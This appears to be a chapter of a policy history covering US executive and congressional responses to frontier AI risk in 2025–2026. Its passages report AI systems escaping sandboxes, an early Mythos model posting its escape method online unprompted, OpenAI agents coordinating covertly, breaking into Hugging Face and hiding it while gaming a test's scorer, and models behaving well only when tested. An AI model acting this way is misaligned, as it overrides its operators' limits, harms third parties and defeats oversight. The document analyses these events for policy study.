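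Later in 2025, Kokotajlo said he expected AGI later than he had before. Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry about having been misled. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had never been certain of the date. When they published, they called 2027 the single most likely year, and their middle estimates were somewhat later. But a year in the title makes it easy to read the date as a firm prediction. Krishnan's reaction shows the risk that officials who believe in a danger because of a date will stop believing when the date moves. In 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier again.

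Marcus exaggerated when he went on to claim that the country had built its entire national policy around imminent AGI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was largely about deregulation, data centers and exports, which the government would probably have pursued anyway for commercial reasons.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which stated the ideas in the June hearing much more precisely. The bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, which already had experience with classified tests of AI models. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying a model, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke that rule.

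Beall had urged Congress in June to create a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. Three months later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed almost exactly that. They had been working on AI oversight since 2023, so they may not have got the idea from him, but it was circulating among people who talked to Congress.

The bill lists several kinds of harm that the program would look for:

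- loss of control, which includes an AI breaking its operators' rules, pursuing goals they did not intend or interfering with attempts to shut it down
- scheming, in which an AI deceives people by hiding its abilities or aims, or by undermining their oversight
- use of AI as a weapon by foreign governments or terrorists
- threats to critical infrastructure
- serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the job market

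The concept of scheming came almost directly from the research literature. Apollo Research and Anthropic had both published experiments on it in the previous year, and the blackmail test and the sleeper agents would each fit at least one of the first two definitions. The senators also copied the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from Biden's revoked executive order, along with its weaknesses.

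They went further than the order did on superintelligence. They defined it as AI that can work on its own toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and change itself in ways that might escape human control. The Energy Department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan's options for dealing with superintelligence could include nationalizing its development.

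The definition of loss of control is too loose. Read literally, it covers a customer service chatbot that offers a refund against company rules, because the chatbot has deviated from its operator's instructions. If officials had to report on every such case, the serious ones would soon be hard to find. Requiring that the behavior be significant and hard to correct would have helped.

On the four levels of engagement, the bill counts as use of research, and it uses research in more detail than anything in the Senate's 2024 roadmap. It would become a commitment only if Congress passed it and funded the tests. The program would then face the problem Anthropic had with Claude, that a model could pass an official evaluation by behaving well when it detects a test. The Energy Department would therefore need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

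## The White House and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Less than two months later President Trump, who had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, signed an order inviting companies to show such models to the government before release.

His advisers had given little sign that this was coming. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had blamed fear of AI on a "doomer industrial complex" that wanted regulations that suited it. Michael Kratsios, who leads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer. In the spring of 2026, officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee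 to weaken or drop state AI safety bills.

### What Anthropic reported

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's developers don't know about. Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. Anthropic tested how well its models could write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's other defenses, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer by themselves.

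Outsiders could check only a few of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic said that over 99% had no patch yet and that it would be irresponsible to describe those flaws. That was a good reason to withhold the details, but it meant officials had to take the total on trust. Programmers could examine the published examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

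AISLE, a company that also uses AI to find software flaws, replied that small, freely available models could recognize several of the published flaws when shown the right piece of code. If so, keeping one model off the market would protect people less than it seemed. But much of the work of finding a flaw is picking the right piece of code out of millions of lines, and a model that recognizes a flaw may still be unable to exploit it.

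Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before other developers had similar models. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* lists large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software.

The model's system card also reported that a tester had told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computing environment and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being told to. An official could read the escape as a hacking result, but the posts were a small case of loss of control.

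### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results within a week. It first gave Mythos Preview hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The other test was closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network in which an intruder needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to complete control, and estimated that a human professional would take about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

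With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and it shows a large improvement, though a less dramatic one than the rise from no completed attacks to three.

The simulated network also had nobody watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. But the institute, which had no product to sell, had shown that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside. Many hospitals and local utilities have networks like that.

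### The Treasury, the chief of staff and the Pentagon

Financial officials were among the first to act. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Axios' *Scoop* describes a worry that hackers would use the model to breach the financial system, and a hope that banks and agencies would use it to find their weaknesses first.

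By mid-April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, was testing Mythos Preview, Axios reported. Some of the intelligence agencies were also testing it, and the Treasury wanted access.

This was awkward, because the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Amodei in late February to accept the Pentagon's terms within days. When he did not, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products, although that instruction was on hold during the lawsuit.

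On April 17 Amodei went to the West Wing to meet Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A Trump adviser told Axios that the dispute had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and decide how much of it was nonsense. Bessent accepted that Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here", according to someone familiar with his thinking. Both sides called the meeting productive. The White House's statement mentioned balancing innovation with "ensuring safety". The Commerce Department had previously dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute.

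Some officials thought their colleagues were falling for a sales pitch. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one told Axios, adding that the tactic was working. Another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Agencies feared the model and also wanted to use it, and because both motives pushed them in the same direction, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

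Later that month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation. One source told Axios the guidance was a way to "save face and bring em back in". The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military and intelligence systems, was already using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

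Anthropic planned to expand access to Claude Mythos Preview from roughly 50 companies to 120, but White House officials objected on security grounds. They also said they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those companies and the government. Anthropic denied that it lacked the capacity.

### From a scrapped draft to an executive order

At the start of May, *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering a formal review of new models, perhaps similar to one that Britain was developing. A day later, the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China.

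Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, and the White House had invited leading AI executives. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR. Sacks had already left his job as AI adviser to join the president's council of science advisers, but he evidently kept some influence. Trump signed a version of the order in private on June 2.

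Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the late-May draft as nearly identical to the final text. Both could be right if officials had dropped the mandatory testing before May 21.

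The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about computer security. It required agencies to strengthen the defenses of military and civilian systems within 30 days. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

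Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way to measure how well a model can hack, with advice from White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting others, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

A test result therefore triggers the review, whereas Biden's order used a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. This avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold, but because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will trigger a review.

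If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. Under the text, this review happens before anyone outside the company and the government gets the model. That would give officials more time if they found something alarming than a review 30 days before public release, which is how some accounts describe it.

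They could do little about it under the order, however. Companies may decline to take part, and Trump added a clause that bars using the section as authority for mandatory licenses, preclearance or permits. The review also measures only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order covered biological and nuclear weapons and models that evade human control.

### Two weeks without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 by other means. Anthropic had just released the model for general use. It had the same underlying abilities as the company's new Mythos 5 but more safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick cited national security powers and told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House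 asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. In a statement that Willison (2026) copied to his technology blog, it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The concern seems to have started at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's security researchers thought users could jailbreak Fable 5, and the company's chief executive raised this with the White House, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would jailbreak it too. The evidence was narrow and concerned misuse by people.

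In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back on June 30. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, using the word in a different sense from AI researchers.

Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks. These promises were voluntary, but the company had just lost its newest product for more than two weeks and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Developers that remember Fable 5 will find it harder to refuse a voluntary review.

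Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed process, Axios reported. Anthropic wanted the process written into law.

### A rulebook that few people could read

Trump had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, the White House said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with invited companies. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document and later had to rely on memory, sources told Axios.

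People briefed on the meetings described the framework's main terms to Axios. It covers closed-source models, which users cannot download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from across the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

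That last request creates a problem. A nearly finished model shows testers more accurately what the public will get, but by then the developer has spent the money and probably set a release date, so it has a strong incentive to treat a warning as just something to patch.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall an open one that people have already downloaded. There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion, since small companies and security researchers depend on open models, and a voluntary American scheme would not bind the Chinese developers who release some of the best ones. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings. A week earlier its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who champions open models, had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington, according to Axios' *White House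 plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that Nvidia may have obtained the exemption, but doesn't show that it did.

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a published list of tests would show attackers what to look for and let developers train models to pass. The case for keeping the rules on who is covered secret is much weaker. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, a gap that became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

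### Cato's objection

The libertarian Cato Institute objected to how much discretion this left to the president's officials. In an essay written after the Democrats won the November midterm elections, it warned the new Congress against passing a safety law that would give the executive branch even more discretion.

Cato noted that the same model can help a criminal plan a cyberattack and help a citizen run a political campaign. It argued that an official who can shut down a model for safety reasons can also shut one down because its answers are politically unwelcome or its owner is out of favor. Cato wanted the law to name one responsible agency and to define catastrophic risk precisely. It pointed to a draft bill from Anthropic, which defines the threshold as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The government would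 have to prove its case to a judge, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

Cato was wrong to blame the White House's "evaluation framework", which gives officials no power to stop anything. The Fable 5 episode supports its objection much better. Lutnick's letter gave no details and took effect at once, while another department was fighting Anthropic in court. But the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to hurt it, and the government lifted the restrictions within three weeks. That looks more like a clumsy response to a real worry about jailbreaks than like revenge.

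The proposed threshold would also settle less than Cato hopes, because a judge would have to decide how likely 50 deaths are before a release, not count them afterwards. Expert witnesses disagreed about that likelihood in the Senate's 2023 hearing on biological weapons. Judicial review would still force officials to give reasons, which Anthropic could not get in June.

Cato also suggested holding companies liable for harm their AI agents cause during development, as they are for harm that employees cause on the job. Officials would then not have to approve or forbid models, but a large enough catastrophe might kill the people who would otherwise sue.

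### Trump's view of extinction

On September 10 a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He answered, "No, I don't have any" (Mason 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He was concerned that the United States would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year.

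The subject had come up because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic that week, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These are personal estimates, so a president could reasonably doubt them, but Trump did not say what he found unconvincing. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that on September 21 he insisted robots would not attack people any time soon.

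Trump was more willing to discuss AI dangers with China. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, links to a report that the two leaders agreed safety measures were needed. The article also says that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of the technology and thinks it can't be held back.

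A government that detects an AI-driven attack on its power grid needs to find out quickly whether another government ordered it, even if it dismisses the risk of extinction. Mark Beall had suggested a similar dialogue to the House in June 2025, but his reason was the danger of losing control of AI, which Trump rejects.

### The accord of September 29

Four days after the China announcement, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They agreed to four layers of checks, set out in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

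- controls that monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes them when they don't
- an outside auditor that assesses both
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised it as "tremendous self-policing". No law enforces it, and the companies choose their own auditors. It covers a wider range of dangers than the June order, which measured whether a person could use a model to hack. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that break into systems on their own. Its first layer includes tracking the models' "alignment", this time in something close to the researchers' sense.

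On the same day, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In a federal document from the end of 2026, the term can therefore refer to the chatbot on a government website. Counts of how often officials mentioned superintelligence will show a sudden jump unrelated to their beliefs.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

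On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027.

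Trump described the group's job as keeping America in the lead. Its first meeting, in late October, was about whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission and had opened an investigation of several AI companies. Like Sacks, he is suspicious of the industry's motives, and he has warned against letting companies use safety as an excuse to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

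On November 5 the Justice Department created its own task force, which will work with Clayton. It targets foreign governments, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). All of these targets misuse AI or tamper with it.

Members of Clayton's group met the six signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives no date for publishing an audit. The officials also repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography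 were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

### Fear of AI, or fear of hackers?

Platformer's columnist, Casey Newton, thought the turnabout showed that officials had belatedly realized concern about AI safety was not mere hand-wringing. In his view, the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies. (Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The administration's actions partly support his view. Although it believed it was in a race with China, it objected when an American company wanted to give more customers a better model, and it later took another model off the market.

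But the decisions of the spring and summer fit narrower concerns better. Bessent was thinking about the banks. CISA and the NSA defend computer networks, and they had a tool that could find vulnerabilities in them. Lutnick acted on a report about jailbreaks and tried to keep the models from foreigners. The June order included no tests for biological weapons or for models that evade control, although it was the obvious place for them and the wording could have been copied from Biden's order. None of these officials appears to have publicly mentioned the early Mythos model that posted its escape method online, although it was in the same system card as the hacking results.

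The Pentagon's behavior also suggests that the administration had not come to fear losing control of AI. While other departments were growing alarmed about Mythos Preview, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, which would have been hard to reconcile with such a fear.

The hacking evidence was also easier to check and act on than earlier warnings. Officials could run the model themselves and see it find flaws in software on their own computers. Agencies responsible for fixing such flaws already existed, with staff and legal powers. Officials did not have to accept a forecast about future systems, as Amodei had asked senators to do in 2023, so even those who dismissed talk of superintelligence could act on all of the evidence.

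The events of the autumn are harder to explain this way, because the accord covers biology and the October guidance from three agencies deals with loss of control. The Hugging Face breach probably accounts for much of that change. An AI agent that breaks into a company without orders is both a cybersecurity problem for the victim and a loss of control for the developer, and an official can't deal with one and ignore the other. So parts of the administration came to work on loss of control through computer security, without adopting the belief that usually goes with that work, which the president was publicly denying.

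Of the four levels of engagement, the administration reached commitment on AI-assisted hacking. It assigned staff, set deadlines and, for two weeks in June, acted at real economic cost to an American company. On loss of control, it reached the level of use, in the accord and the guidance. By November, funding had not grown to match, and the Commerce Department's testing center was still tiny.

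## Congress after the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, dozens of members of Congress called for new laws. About a week later House members left to campaign for the midterm elections, and none of the main AI safety bills had reached the House floor.

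### The spring of 2026

Members were already uneasy in April, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story that Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, posted on his website, describes the discussion. Members asked about chatbots that handle sensitive government data, pornographic fakes and the energy AI uses. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

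Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill people, but he wanted serious government funding for safety research. Mark Beall, who had warned the House about superintelligence in June 2025, said the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

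John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had nearly the opposite fear from Crane's. He worried that a model might reach its own moral conclusion and stop American forces from taking lethal action. That would also be a case of AI defying its operators, though not one that researchers who study loss of control usually have in mind.

A week after the roundtable, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a House committee's staff a classified briefing on their newest models and what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On May 13, 35 members signed a letter about frontier AI. In June, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters that she would not have started work on a federal framework unless she had believed something needed to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's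 *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack took place between July 11 and 13, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The agents escaped their test environment, connected to the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

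METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The 2016 preprint "Concrete Problems" describes a similar flaw in a cleaning robot that blinds itself to earn its reward.

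The reports gave lawmakers a new kind of evidence. When members asked about Anthropic's blackmail test in 2025, a skeptic could fairly answer that the researchers had invented the company and its executive. Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part. The reports also showed that OpenAI had not known for about a week what its agents had done, a fact that a busy member could easily remember.

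The breach is weaker evidence for some of the larger fears. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at breaking into computers, so agents with other jobs may be much less likely to try it. Cheating on a test is also very different from trying to escape human control permanently. But the agents coordinated and tried to hide what they had done, and both would make a more serious incident harder to stop.

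In August, before METR published, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to stop developing AI. He reminded them that their companies had said they would halt if their systems became too dangerous to control, and said that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the executives did not. Reporter.gr's *«Οι μηχανές δεν ελέγχονται»*, a Greek account of the letter, adds that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were asking the government to support an international effort to slow development.

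### From Coxon's post to Amodei's essay

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had worked there for only four months, after a longer period at OpenAI, and he gave up his equity. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action over the next few days.

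Coxon's claim was about what AI developers believe. His colleague Evan Hubinger confirmed that it was true of him, and giving up equity is a sign of sincerity. But a sincere belief is only indirect evidence about the technology. METR's investigation, published two weeks earlier, was much more informative, but Congress had reacted far less to it.

By Wednesday, members were proposing responses. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency, certification for new models, and criminal penalties for companies. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on testing.

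Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to Altman that day about the Hugging Face breach. Hawley told him that the Senate disaster management subcommittee he leads was investigating it. He called both the test and OpenAI's reported failure to take precautions after discovering the incident "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The letters went further than most of the week's statements by asking OpenAI to account for the breach.

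Ted Cruz, who had joked about Skynet in 2016, said on the television show *The View*, "This is scary stuff." He and the White House AI adviser David Sacks also shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, notes that some of these groups have ties to Anthropic staff. Those ties might be a reason to discount a dramatic post, but they don't change what OpenAI's agents did in July.

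Some Democrats were also unmoved. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

On September 12, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

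OpenAI and Anthropic agreed much less about what Congress should do. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of ongoing talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic feared that the result would let the industry police itself. OpenAI's critics also pointed to the political donations of Greg Brockman, who had told senators in 2016 that AI's designers should not treat safety as an afterthought. He was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, the group had spent more than $8 million that summer to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary.

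### Three days in session

Congress returned on Monday, September 14. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Trump called the alarm over AI a hoax.

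On Tuesday ten House members wrote to their leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the group, which included three Republicans. The letter cited the August investigation's finding that hundreds of agents had organized themselves without authorization, and argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Citing the investigation, three weeks after its publication, counts as use of research on the four levels of engagement.

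The bills they recommended fit the incident less well. They included one that would make companies report on their training data and another on AI's environmental effects, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. Members had written these bills for other purposes, and neither would have kept an agent inside its test environment. A sudden alarm is a good opportunity for sponsors to promote existing bills, even ones that don't address its cause.

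Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on Tuesday on their plan to have the Energy Department test advanced models (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But several Republican senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

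On Wednesday Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require an advanced model to have a "kill switch" that its developer controls. This procedure lets the Senate move a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy rejected it as another cause of delay.

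The headline of Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) is slightly misleading, because one senator blocked the bill and the other 99 never had to take a position. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Kennedy had chosen this route because he thought an ordinary AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably until the new Congress met.

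Johnson then canceled Thursday's votes, so the House began its recess a day early.

Some members kept writing letters. On September 24, the co-chairs of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, and its AI working group asked Trump to seek closer coordination with China on AI testing and incident reports during his meeting with Xi Jinping. The next day, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, which matched part of the request, but diplomats must have been working on it well before the letter arrived.

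### Sanders's private briefing

Late on Wednesday afternoon, Sanders held a one-hour private briefing in the Capitol. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists the three speakers he had announced: Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

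Sanders invited both parties, but almost all who came were Democrats and Kennedy was the only Republican, according to South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which is based largely on NBC News. The session had no transcript or sworn testimony, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out, so the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters.

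Hinton told them that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. He called the breach a "little Chernobyl". He said that AI was now designing better AI, and that the process would get out of control unless people slowed it down. His main reason for urgency, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), was that researchers who used to expect superintelligence in 30 or 50 years now often expected it in a few.

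That shift in opinion is evidence, but the one-year deadline is Hinton's own judgment. Setting a deadline is also risky. "AI 2027" lost the trust of a White House adviser when its forecast changed, and if nothing terrible has happened by September 2027, some of the people who heard Hinton may conclude that he was wrong about the danger as well as the date.

Elizabeth Warren came out saying that people had only the last few minutes left to get meaningful control of agents that were beginning to copy themselves. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species and endangering humanity was enough to take seriously, but he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. SBS and NDTV Profit quote Hinton at length but do not quote Cotra, even though she had studied the incident that brought the lawmakers there.

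### Had politicians heard from researchers before?

Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology and politics, told *The Wall Street Journal* after Coxon's post that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". He described it as a wake-up call.

The claim is hard to accept in the Senate's case. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about loss of control in July 2023, though to a thinly attended subcommittee, and every senator could attend that autumn's closed forums with experts, one of which was about doomsday scenarios. Sanders made a similar mistake in April 2026, when he told a public panel of American and Chinese researchers that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

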